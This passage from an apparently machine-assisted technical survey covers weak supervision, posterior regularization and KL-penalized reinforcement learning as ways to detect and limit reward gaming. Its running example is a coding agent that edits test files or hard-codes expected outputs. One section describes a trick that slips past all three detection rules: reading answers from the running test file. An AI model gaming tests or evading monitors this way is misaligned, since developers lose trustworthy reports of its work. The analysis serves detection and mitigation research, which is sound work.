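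| Generalized expectation | ln p_N(b\|E_p[φ]) | The model's own average | nK³, or nK⁴ if φ looks at pairs of labels |
| Posterior regularization | max over q of ln p_N(b\|E_q[φ]) − KL(q‖p) | The average of a nearby distribution q | nK², repeated during each projection |
| Constraint-driven learning | max over Y of ln p_N(b\|φ(X, Y)) + ln p(Y\|X) | The total in one best labelling | A search, often approximate |

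Approximating the measurement objective with generalized expectation moves the average inside the noise term, which loses some information. Suppose a reviewer knows that exactly one of two tasks needs a test edit. If a model gives each task an independent 50% chance of needing one, the expected number of edits is one, so generalized expectation scores the model as perfect. But the probability that exactly one task needs an edit is only 50% under this model, compared with 100% under a model that gives one task a 100% chance and the other 0%. The measurement objective therefore favours the second model, while generalized expectation scores both the same.

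Posterior regularization doesn't restore it, because the uncertain model already lies in Q and so has zero penalty. The degenerate solution from label regularization is therefore still possible. For a simple classifier, the two methods also shift predictions in nearly the same direction. A small tilt lowers the log-odds of every example by λ, which lowers each prediction by about λpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so predictions near 0.5 again change the most.

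The main advantage of posterior regularization over generalized expectation is speed. The gradient of generalized expectation depends on how each model feature varies together with each constraint feature, which is slow to compute for sequences. Posterior regularization separates the two sets of features by introducing the intermediate distribution q. With 11 labels, one pass of generalized expectation takes on the order of 11 times as long as one pass of posterior regularization, or 121 times if the constraint concerns pairs of neighbouring labels. However, posterior regularization needs several passes to find λ, which offsets some of the gain.

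Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, reached the same objective by another route and compared their method's accuracy with that of generalized expectation. On ten document-classification tests, the projection method was significantly better in three and generalized expectation in two. On apartment advertisements, where the task is to mark fields such as rent and size, projection scored 61.2% and generalized expectation 66.6% with the same constraints. Projection rose to 68.1% when the researchers added the constraint that 90% of neighbouring words belong to the same field. Generalized expectation could have used that constraint too, but the researchers judged the nK⁴ computation this required impractical for real data with tens of labels.

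Constraint-driven learning goes one step further and replaces the distribution q with its single best labelling, or a short list of the best. This discards the model's uncertainty, and the user has to set the penalty weights by hand instead of stating a target. On labelling the fields of citations, Bellare and colleagues' method scored 74.6% with five labelled examples and 94.8% with 300, while constraint-driven learning scored 71.0% and 88.2%. Not all of the gap with 300 examples can be due to the treatment of uncertainty. Bellare and colleagues' underlying model scored 94.0% with the same number of labels and no constraints, so it was probably stronger to begin with.

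The same idea applies to a whole Bayesian analysis. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, by Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), starts from the fact that Bayes' rule is the solution to a minimization problem involving KL divergence. Adding constraints to that problem yields a distribution over models that may not follow from any choice of prior.

### Neural text generators

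The methods above rely on models whose posteriors can be calculated exactly. A neural text generator doesn't allow this, because each word it produces depends on everything before it. *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation* (Li and Rush, 2020) adapts posterior regularization to generators that turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The generator has a hidden state for each word, meant to show which field of the table the word describes.

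They could not compute the tilted distribution, so they trained a second network to stand in for q. Its simpler structure makes its averages easy to calculate, and they trained it together with the generator by gradient descent. The constraints become penalties with a fixed weight. One constraint is that a phrase that copies the restaurant's name should have the "name" state, and another is that each field in the table should be used once in expectation.

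On validation data, the generator scored 72.93 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. It scored 69.10 without the penalties and 69.36 when the researchers fixed the states in advance by rule. A plain generator with no hidden states scored 70.81, so adding states improved the score only when the penalties were used. Li and Rush observed that fixed labels often force a wrong choice when two fields have the same value, whereas a penalty lets the model choose from context. On test data, the lead over the plain generator was smaller, at 67.12 to 66.34.

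The constraints apply to the generator's hidden states, and only indirectly to the text it writes. They also depend on a simple rule that looks for words copied from the table, so it finds no match when a sentence calls a restaurant "cheap" and the table gives a price of less than ten dollars.

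## What does distant supervision add, and what does its noise cost?

Known proportions and expectation constraints describe a group without labelling its members. **Distant supervision** labels each example using a database or a simple rule instead of a person, and many of the labels are wrong as a result.

### Matching a database to text

In its narrow sense, distant supervision is a method for extracting facts from text. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) took 1.8 million facts of 102 types, such as who directed a film or which country contains a city, from Freebase, a large public database. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both entities in a known fact and used them as training examples for that type of fact. Earlier systems had learned from about 17,000 hand-labelled examples.

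Some matches are wrong. Freebase records that France contains Nantes, so the method takes "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" as an example of how writers state that a country contains a city. To reduce the effect of such errors, Mintz and colleagues pooled the wording of all sentences about the same pair and trained a classifier to weight each pattern. "The capital of" recurs across many pairs and gets a high weight, while the wording of the Nantes sentence is too rare to have much effect. The system extracted 10,000 facts that were not in its training data, 67.6% of which were correct.

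Recurring errors do more harm. *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) gives the example of Roger McNamee, who founded the investment firm Elevation Partners. A newspaper sentence calls him "a managing director at Elevation Partners", and distant supervision labels it as a statement about founding. Newspapers often use the phrase "a managing director at", so a classifier may learn that managing directors are founders.

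Riedel and colleagues checked 100 matched sentences for each of three types of fact in the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. For nationality, 38% of the *New York Times* matches did not express the fact, compared with 20% in Wikipedia. The figures were 35% and 20% for place of birth, and 20% and 10% for places that contain other places. Much of Freebase came from Wikipedia, whose articles tend to state such facts outright. A news story may mention a person and a country together only because something happened there.

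They therefore assumed that at least one matched sentence expresses the fact, rather than that every one does. Their model has one variable for the relation between two names and a yes-or-no variable for each sentence that mentions both. Training requires at least one "yes" for a known fact but doesn't specify which sentence gets it, just as a label proportion doesn't specify which members of a group have the label. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, precision was 91%, compared with 87% under the stronger assumption.

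The weaker assumption also fails if every sentence about a pair is a false match. *Robust Distant Supervision Relation Extraction via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Xu and Wang, 2018) trains an agent to move suspect sentences from the positive examples to the negative ones. The agent's reward is the improvement in a classifier trained on the cleaned data, and the paper reports consistent gains on *New York Times* text. But the data used to measure the improvement had the same noisy labels, and the agent filtered that data too, so a higher score could mean that the labels had become more accurate or only that they had become easier to predict. The paper caps the number of sentences the agent can remove in each round, which limits the second possibility but doesn't rule it out.

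Gaps in the database also cause errors. Mintz and colleagues drew their negative examples from entity pairs that Freebase does not link, although some of those pairs are related. In *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*, Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues model the missing facts instead of treating whatever the database lacks as false.

### Rules that each label many examples

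The 2016 safety proposal used "distant supervision" more broadly, to include any rule that generates many weak labels. DeepDive can combine several such rules. In its marriage example, known couples supply positive labels, and pairs in relations that rarely overlap with marriage, such as siblings, supply negative ones. The phrase "and his wife" is common in the positive examples and rare in the negative ones, so the system can learn that it indicates marriage even though many individual labels are wrong. Shin and colleagues designed DeepDive to give each extracted fact a probability, so that about 90% of the facts with probability 0.9 should be true. A user might keep only those above 0.95, then look through the errors and revise the rules.

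Rules often contradict each other. The developers of several such systems had put their rules in a fixed order and used the first label that any rule returned. Tuning the order could take weeks. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaced the ordering with a statistical model. A **labelling function** is a short program that returns a label for an example or abstains. The model gives each function a probability of returning a label and a probability of being right when it does. Fitting the model finds the values that best explain the observed outputs. The fitted model then computes a probability for each example's true label.

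A classifier trains on these probabilities. If an example has an 80% chance of being positive, its training loss is 80% of the loss for a positive label plus 20% of the loss for a negative one. With the same rules, this raised F1 by an average of 2.34 points over the fixed ordering. F1 combines precision with the share of true facts found. Ratner and colleagues also prove that adding unlabelled data shrinks the error at the same rate as adding labelled data would, provided the model describes the rules correctly.

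The classifier can also handle examples that no rule covers. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which presents a system that implements data programming, describes a sentence about a muscle disease that appeared after a patient received magnesium. All 33 rules abstained, but the trained network correctly identified the link between the chemical and the disease in the sentence.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

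It may seem impossible to measure a rule's accuracy without any correct labels. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, show how to do it with three rules and a little algebra. Write each rule's output as +1 for "gamed" and −1 for "honest", and let a be twice the rule's accuracy minus one, so that a coin toss has a = 0 and a perfect rule has a = 1. If two rules make their errors independently, the average product of their outputs is

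E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂.

The left side needs no correct labels, because it is just the rate of agreement on a different scale (twice the rate, minus one). Suppose the first and second rules agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8.

Then a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4, so the rules are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. Reversing all three signs fits equally well but would make every rule worse than chance, so the method must also assume that the rules are better than chance on average.

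Independence is the more fragile assumption. If we replace the second rule with a reworded copy of the third, both are 70% accurate and they always agree. The products become 0.32, 0.32 and 1. The same formula now rates the two copies as 100% accurate and the good rule as only 66%, though its true accuracy is 90%. The formula uses only agreement, so it can't distinguish two rules that make the same mistakes from two that make none. The Snorkel paper gives an extreme case with ten rules. Five always agree and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. The best-fitting model that assumes independence rates the first five at 100% and the others at 50%.

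People often write overlapping rules, for example by searching for slightly different versions of the same phrase. Data programming lets users declare which rules are related, and doing so added 2.3 points of F1 on a task of finding disease names. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) detects these relationships automatically by checking whether one rule's output helps to predict another's beyond what the estimated true label explains. This took 15 seconds for 100 rules and raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points on real extraction tasks. The method needs enough good rules to estimate the true label. If every rule makes the same mistake, the method can't distinguish that mistake from the truth using their outputs alone.

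### Three rules for the coding agent

The team could write three simple rules for detecting gaming. The figures below are the team's estimates of how often each rule flags a gamed output and how often it flags an honest one.

| Rule | Flags gamed outputs | Flags honest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a test file | 50% | 5% |
| Contains a literal expected output | 50% | 10% |
| Passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | 80% | 10% |

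The first rule detects half of the gaming because test edits make up half of it. The 5% comes from the human work. The second rule flags 90% of hard-coded outputs and 10% of all others, so it flags 50% of gamed outputs overall. The third rule also flags honest code with a bug that the visible tests miss.

Suppose the second and third rules flag an output and the first does not. The prior odds of gaming are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. If the rules are independent, each one multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two rates:

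0.67 × (0.50/0.95) × (0.50/0.10) × (0.80/0.10) = 14.

Odds of 14 to 1 correspond to a probability of 93%. The next table compares estimates like this one with the actual shares in the example, assuming that the second and third rules are independent within each of the agent's three kinds of output.

| Rules that flag the output | Estimated chance of gaming | Actual share gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 93% | 96% |
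| Third only | 61% | 23% |
| First only | 45% | 100% |
| None | 4% | 1% |

The estimate is badly wrong when only the third rule flags an output. This happens for 70 of 1,000 outputs, of which 16 are hard-coded and 54 are honest code with bugs. The missing flag from the first rule excludes one of the agent's only two tricks, and the missing flag from the second nearly excludes the other, but the formula treats each as weak evidence and cuts the odds by only about half. The estimate is wrong for outputs flagged only by the first rule for a different reason. Human programmers sometimes edit tests for good reason, but this agent never does, so the team's 5% doesn't apply to it.

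In this case the rules' outputs would reveal the problem. The first two rules flag the same output 2% of the time, although chance would give 5.2%, yet each flags the same outputs as the third rule more often than chance. Three rules that are independent given the true label cannot produce that combination. The team could declare the first two rules mutually exclusive, which data programming supports, or estimate the two kinds of gaming separately.

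A trick that evades all three rules would leave no such trace. Suppose the agent writes code that reads the expected answers from whichever test file is running. The code edits no test, contains no literal answer, and passes the hidden tests too if it can read their file. All three rules then label the output honest, and their agreement makes them look more accurate.

Noisy labels can give a good estimate of the overall share of gamed outputs. The third rule flags 38% of all outputs. If it flags 80% of gamed outputs and 10% of honest ones, the share of gaming must be (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 40%. This estimate is correct even though many individual flags are wrong. But the correction depends on error rates that may change during training. If the agent moves to harder tasks and 20% of its honest outputs fail the hidden tests, the rule flags 44% of outputs, and the team would calculate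 that gaming had risen to 49% when it was still 40%.

### Weak labels for judging language models

Researchers have applied the same methods, with mixed results, to reward models, which score a language model's outputs. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) used Snorkel to combine simple rules for guessing which of two responses people prefer. On three datasets, the resulting labels matched the original ones 52.97%, 56.56% and 64.45% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even many such labels won't help much if the rules leave out most of what people care about.

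Better sources give better results. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used existing reward models and language-model judges as the rules, to pick a correct answer from many attempts at a question. The system, Weaver, discards the weakest judges and estimates the accuracy of the rest from their agreement. It needs correct labels for only 1% of the data, mainly to estimate how often answers are right. Weaver outperformed a plain average of the judges' scores by 17.1%.

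However, language-model judges often share errors. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agreement-based method that assumes independent judges, and it did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings. Unlike the three-rule formula, that method separately estimates how well each judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. The coding agent's rules would also need separate estimates, because they miss gaming far more often than they wrongly flag honest work.

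FUSE checks whether judges are dependent without using correct labels. It measures how strongly two judges' scores vary together, and how strongly those two vary together with a third. If the judges are independent given the true label, the ratio of these two measures is the same for every pair combined with the same third judge. Unequal ratios therefore prove that the judges are dependent, though dependent judges can also have equal ratios. FUSE adjusts the score at which each judge counts an answer as correct until the ratios are as similar as possible. It then beat the plain average in every setting except a set of mathematical olympiad problems.

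Weaver and FUSE estimate whether an answer is correct, not whether the model gamed its reward. A judge that recognises every wrong answer would flag the coding agent's unintentional bugs along with its hard-coded answers. Noise also matters more when the labels are used as rewards. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for reinforcement learning with few trusted answers, can construct a likely answer to an unlabelled question and reward the model for matching it. Because a wrong label can then make the policy worse, the framework filters, reweights or corrects doubtful labels before they affect training.

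## How can an average be imposed on a policy trained by reinforcement learning?

A team can impose an average during reinforcement learning by adding a term to the reward. Posterior regularization helps predict the term's effect, because it tilts a model's predictions until they meet a constraint, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tilts a policy in the same way. Several research groups have used this connection to control averages, such as the share of generated biographies that are about women. Most tested only whether the average changed. The methods designed to prevent reward gaming instead limit the proxy reward itself.

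### The reward as a constraint

The usual objective for training language models is to maximize

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward for output y on task x, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could reach any policy at all, the best one would be

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β is an exponential tilt of the reference model, with the reward as the constraint feature and 1/β as the multiplier. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, prove that staying as close as possible to the reference model while earning at least a given average reward has a solution of the same form. So a team that trains with a KL penalty is already imposing an expectation constraint on the reward,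 and its choice of β sets the target indirectly.

On any one task, the tilt scales the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. Suppose that on a hard task the reference model passes the visible tests honestly 1% of the time and passes by editing a test file another 1%. With β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(10), or about 22,000. The optimal policy passes 99.8% of the time, and half of those passes come from editing tests.

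To reduce the test edits, the team can subtract λφ from the reward, where φ is 1 for an output that edits a test file and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp((r − λφ)/β). Lowering the coding agent's rate from 20% to 5% requires multiplying the odds of a test edit by 0.2105, as calculated for posterior regularization. If every task had the same rate, this would take λ = 0.156 when β = 0.1. A penalty this small compared with the reward of 1 for passing would be enough because a weak KL penalty makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in reward. The same λ would cut test edits on the hard task above from 50% to 17% of outputs.

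### Learning the constraint from examples

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018) worked out the correspondence between posterior regularization and reinforcement learning in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*. The model corresponds to the old policy, the constraint function f to the reward, and the tilted distribution q to the new policy. Refitting the model to q corresponds to updating the policy on samples from q.

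Hu and colleagues used the correspondence to bring inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of expert behaviour, into posterior regularization. They used it to learn constraints that nobody could write out in full. In one task, a model receives a photograph of a person and has to generate an image of the same person in a new pose. The natural constraint is that the head, legs and other parts should match those in a real photograph of that pose. Checking this requires a program that recognises body parts from pixels, so part of the constraint is a neural network.

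The learning rule adjusts the constraint's weights to raise its average score on real examples and lower it on samples from q. Sampling from q directly is hard, so the researchers sampled from the current model and weighted each sample in proportion to exp(αf), where α is the strength of the constraint.

Human raters compared three versions of the image model on 200 test cases. They ranked the version with the learned constraint best in 77% of cases, the version with a fixed constraint in 12% and the unconstrained model in 3%. The fixed constraint used a body-part recogniser that had trained on other photographs and did not adapt to these. The gains were smaller in a second task, filling gaps in sentences from film reviews. The learned constraint reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 30.30 to 28.69.

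On the sentence task, Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler learning rule, which trained the constraint to give high scores to samples from q without comparing them with real text. Perplexity rose to 31.27, worse than with no constraint. They attribute this partly to the poor quality of the samples. The experiments measured output quality and did not test whether the model had learned to exploit its constraint.

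When f is −λφ and λ is the only learned parameter, the rule raises λ while the average of φ under q is above the average in the human examples, and lowers λ when it is below. For the coding agent, the human average is 5%.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

A practical training loop uses the policy's own outputs instead of samples from q:

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current policy and compute the average of φ.
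2. Subtract the target b, multiply the difference by a step size, and add the result to λ. If b is an upper limit, don't let λ fall below zero.
3. Give each output the reward r − λφ and update the policy.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

Suppose 200 of the coding agent's 1,000 outputs edit a test file. That rate is 0.15 above the target of 0.05, so with a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.015. If the policy did not react, λ would reach 0.15 after ten rounds. In practice the rate starts to fall as λ grows, so later steps are smaller. If the rate drops below the target, λ falls too. The team doesn't need to calculate the right penalty in advance, which would be difficult because the rate differs between tasks.

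The penalty λ applies to every test edit, including justified ones. An agent whose task requires changing a test will therefore do so only if the reward for passing exceeds λ.

### A policy that changes its own data

For a simple classifier, a program can compute the exact average over a fixed set of examples. The multiplier loop has to estimate a policy's average from samples while the policy keeps changing, so the estimate is noisy and slightly out of date. If the true rate of test edits is 5%, a batch of 64 outputs contains about three on average, and the observed rate may easily be 2% in one batch and 8% in the next. Averaging over several batches steadies the estimate but mixes in outputs from earlier versions of the policy. Delay also causes overshooting. While the rate is too high, λ keeps growing, and by the time the policy has reacted, λ may be larger than necessary. The rate then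 falls too far, λ shrinks, and the cycle can repeat.

The correspondence with posterior regularization is also less exact for agents that act over many steps. Hu and colleagues treat each example as a situation paired with an action. A tilt can reweight these pairs in any way, but an agent chooses only its actions. For example, a tilt might reduce how often the coding agent works on a project whose tests are already weak, but the agent can achieve this only by not weakening tests earlier. The problem doesn't arise if the agent returns one complete change per task and has no influence over which tasks it gets.

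Constraint features that come from a learned judge present a further difficulty. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well a reward model judges outputs unlike those in its training data. They collected a policy's outputs throughout training and paired each with the initial model's output for the same prompt. They then checked whether the reward model preferred the same output as a larger "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement.

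The reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time when the outputs contained only words that its training data made plausible in context. Agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when the outputs contained implausible words, and such outputs became more common as training went on. A judge that measures φ could become less accurate in the same way, so the measured average might stay at its target while the true average drifted. A script that lists the changed files would still count them correctly.

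### A 50% target for biographies

Khalifa and colleagues first worked out the ideal tilted distribution and then trained a policy to imitate it. They started from a language model that writes short biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and set a target of 50%.

To find λ, they drew a large sample from the original model, gave each text a weight of exp(λφ), where φ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and adjusted λ until the weighted average reached the target. Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. This step doesn't involve the new policy, so λ doesn't have to be readjusted as the policy's average changes, as it does in the multiplier loop.

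The second step trains the policy on sampled texts, weighting each text by its tilted probability divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The sampling model is the original model at first, and the algorithm replaces it with the trained policy whenever the policy has moved closer to the target distribution.

After training, 35.6% of the biographies were about women (36.7% in the paper's table of results). The share had risen nearly fivefold but was still well short of 50%. In a second experiment, the researchers set four targets at once.

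| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.3% |
| Art | 10.0% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The two decreases came much closer to their targets than the two increases. The share for business only had to fall slightly, but the share for sports had to fall by almost half. This is mildly encouraging for the coding agent, where the aim is to make a common behaviour rarer.

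The shortfall could come from a wrong λ or from a policy that failed to learn the target distribution. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021). They took a harder version of the task, in which every biography should be about a scientist and half should be about women. They used the trained policy only to propose texts, and accepted each one with a probability that depended on the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the policy.

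| Source of the biographies | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| About 1 proposal in 10 accepted | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| About 1 proposal in 1,000 accepted | 99.8% | 49.5% |

The tilted distribution was therefore nearly correct, and most of the gap arose when the policy was trained to imitate it. Eikema and colleagues suggest that the target may be too complex to learn accurately, or that models that write one word at a time may be unable to represent it. Rarity probably contributed, since only 0.14% of the original model's biographies were about female scientists. Filtering the policy's outputs closes most of the gap when one in ten is accepted, but getting within a percentage point of 50% takes about a thousand generations per accepted text.

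Both studies depend on simple measurements of the text. Eikema and colleagues estimated gender from the ratio of female to male pronouns, and counted a biography as a scientist's if it contained any word from a list associated with the profession. One of their sample texts describes a writer, translator and philosopher who specializes in the history of show business. A policy can meet the target for "scientists" by producing many texts like this one.

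Khalifa and colleagues saw something very similar to reward gaming in their comparison methods, though they had not set out to test for it. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's score for whether a text was "very positive", and plain reward maximization produced phrases such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Adding a KL penalty gave fluent text with almost no variety. Out of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second text. The ideal solution of that objective would have kept much of the original model's variety, so the collapse came from the training procedure. Each repeated text looks harmless on its own, and the fault becomes obvious only when someone counts the duplicates.

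### Limits on the reward itself

Two earlier methods address a form of reward gaming called over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Neither method treats a higher proxy reward as always better.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards that combine several reward models, each covering a different aspect of language quality. Raising a component's score improves the text only up to some threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these thresholds depend strongly on how the components correlate, so measuring each threshold separately may give the wrong values for the combination.

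Their method keeps the average score of each component from exceeding its threshold. Each component has a multiplier, so the weights adjust during training instead of being fixed in advance. The researchers report that this improves evaluation performance. They also developed a version that searches for the thresholds during a single training run. Finding a threshold still requires some measure of true quality, which the proxy replaced because it is hard to obtain.

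Dai and colleagues later tested this method with reward models of three sizes, using the gold model to track true quality. The method held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. They concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when over-optimization begins. They also found training unstable, which they attribute to the multipliers. They were comparing the method with one of their own, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Still, it makes sense that the gold reward kept changing, because many different policies can have the same average proxy reward.

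Dai and colleagues' method limits individual words instead of an average. The reward model is also trained to predict the next word in its training data, and reinforcement learning then assigns the lowest possible value to any word that this prediction rules out. In their experiments, the gold reward rose with the proxy for all three sizes of reward model and ended higher than with any of the five alternatives. The gold model was itself a neural network, and Dai and colleagues note that human preferences are less consistent, so the advantage might be smaller with real users.

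In *Countering Reward Over-Optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) object that a KL penalty takes a lot of compute to tune and regulates only the policy, not the reward function. They use human demonstrations to recalibrate the reward. The policy is trained to match the reward that a demonstration earns, and gains nothing by exceeding it. If a person's answer scores 6, a strange answer that scores 9 is a worse match than an answer that scores 6.

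This helps when gaming pushes the reward above the human level, as it often can when a reward model's scores have no natural maximum. It would do little for the coding agent, because a change that hard-codes the answers earns 1, the same as a human change that passes the visible tests. The team would have to match a feature that differs between human and gamed changes, such as the rate of test edits.

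### A target for a whole distribution

A team may want to control a full histogram instead of a single average. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer do this for the opinions a language model expresses. They argue that reward maximization exaggerates majorities. When they trained a reward model on simulated preferences split 75 to 25, the policy trained most strongly against it chose the majority's side on 93% of new questions, about the same as with unanimous preferences (92%).

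They therefore add a second penalty to the usual objective:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − w KL(p‖q).

Here p is the share of the policy's answers that express each perspective, q is the share that the developer wants, and w is the strength of the new penalty. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best policy for a given prompt changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary training would give them. The new share of each perspective is proportional to

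p₀^(1−a) × q^a, with a = w/(w + β),

where p₀ is its share after ordinary training. If the coding agent's team used this to move the rate of test edits from 20% toward 5%, equal weights would give 10.3%. With w a hundred times as large as β, the ratio that Dierking and colleagues used in their experiments, the rate would be 5.1%.

Estimating these shares separately for each prompt would take too many samples, so their practical method, **stance-distribution matching**, pools answers across prompts. For each update, the policy writes eight answers to each of eight questions. One language-model judge decides which questions are relevant to the value in question, such as individualism, and another places each answer to those questions on a scale from 1 to 7. A running histogram covers roughly the last 256 answers. Each answer then earns an extra reward of

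ln q(s) − ln p̂(s),

where s is its position on the scale and p̂ is the running estimate. If the target for a position is 20% but 40% of recent answers took it, another such answer loses 0.69. If only 5% took it, another one gains 1.39. Unlike a multiplier that keeps growing while a violation lasts, this extra reward depends only on the current gap. It fades as the histogram approaches the target, so a steady pull from the main reward can keep the policy some distance away.

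If the judge marks an answer as malformed (for example, empty, off-topic or incoherent), the answer receives a fixed penalty and does not enter the histogram. The researchers set this penalty so that a malformed answer always scores worse than a usable answer in the wrong position. Otherwise, a policy might avoid the stance penalty by writing nonsense.

Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs with one base model. Each run rewarded one end of one cultural value and set a target histogram for another.

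| Run | Share choosing the rewarded side | Value with a target | Distance to the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% → 97% | Attitude to hierarchy | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Second | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs the policy moved toward the target while still learning what the reward favoured. The second run stayed much further from the target, partly because many questions about individualism also involved the rewarded value. Most of its improvement came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, against a target of zero.

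Pooling also weakens the guarantee. Dierking and colleagues point out that a policy can answer every question one-sidedly and still match the target if different questions favour different sides in the right proportions. They consider the pooled target arguably more natural for opinions, since each user sees only one answer. It would be less suitable for the coding agent, because a correct overall rate of test edits could hide a project where the agent edits tests constantly.

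The same judge supplied the extra reward and measured the distance to the target, so some of the reported improvement could come from the policy adapting to how that judge scores. The researchers suggest repeating the test with better-validated judges. The runs show that a team can control a histogram during reward training, but they don't test reward gaming because they had no separate measure of true quality for the rewarded value.

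## Does reward gaming shift measurable statistics in trained models?

Reward gaming often shifts a statistic by a large amount when the policy adds a visible pattern to its outputs, such as a favoured word or a sentence of self-praise. There is less evidence of such shifts for task shortcuts, where the policy gets a rewarded answer without doing the work, and least for errors of substance, such as a false medical claim that the judge misses.

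To measure such shifts, researchers need training runs in which they know what the gaming looks like and when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) introduced CHERRL, a training environment that provides such runs by planting a known bias in an AI judge.

### Planted biases and two statistics

Eight runs trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, either to follow instructions or to answer health questions. One judge gave each answer a clean score from 0 to 1 against a written list of criteria. A second judge checked only for one planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The four planted features were certain words or phrases, a warm closing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part structure. Each feature had one run on each dataset.

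The researchers followed two statistics through training. The **reward gap** is the average difference between the biased and the clean score over the N outputs sampled at step t:

G(t) = (1/N) Σ (J_biased − J_clean).

The two scores differ only by the bonus, so the gap is half the share of outputs that earn it. A gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the planted feature in a fifth of the outputs.

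The second statistic, **shortcut prevalence**, is the share of top-scoring outputs (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern written for the planted feature. This share is higher than the shortcut's share of all outputs, because the bonus helps outputs with the shortcut reach the top. For example, test edits make up 20% of the coding agent's outputs. If all of its gamed outputs and half of its honest ones pass the visible tests, test edits make up 29% of the outputs that earn the reward.

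The onset is the first step at which both statistics, each smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. In the table, the odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

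| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over 12 thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

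Self-praise was at first more common in poor answers, and it spread last. The researchers attribute this to training reinforcing a feature along with the good answers that happen to contain it. This makes monitoring harder, because the shortcuts that spread earliest were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so the answers containing them gave no reason for suspicion.

Once gaming began, it usually spread fast. In the "feel free" run, prevalence passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset in every gamed run except the one with the three-part structure. In that run, prevalence took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected the pace. The structure was also harder for the model to write, appearing only 66% of the time when requested outright, compared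 with at least 95% for each of the other features. Such a slow rise would be easy to mistake for ordinary drift in style.

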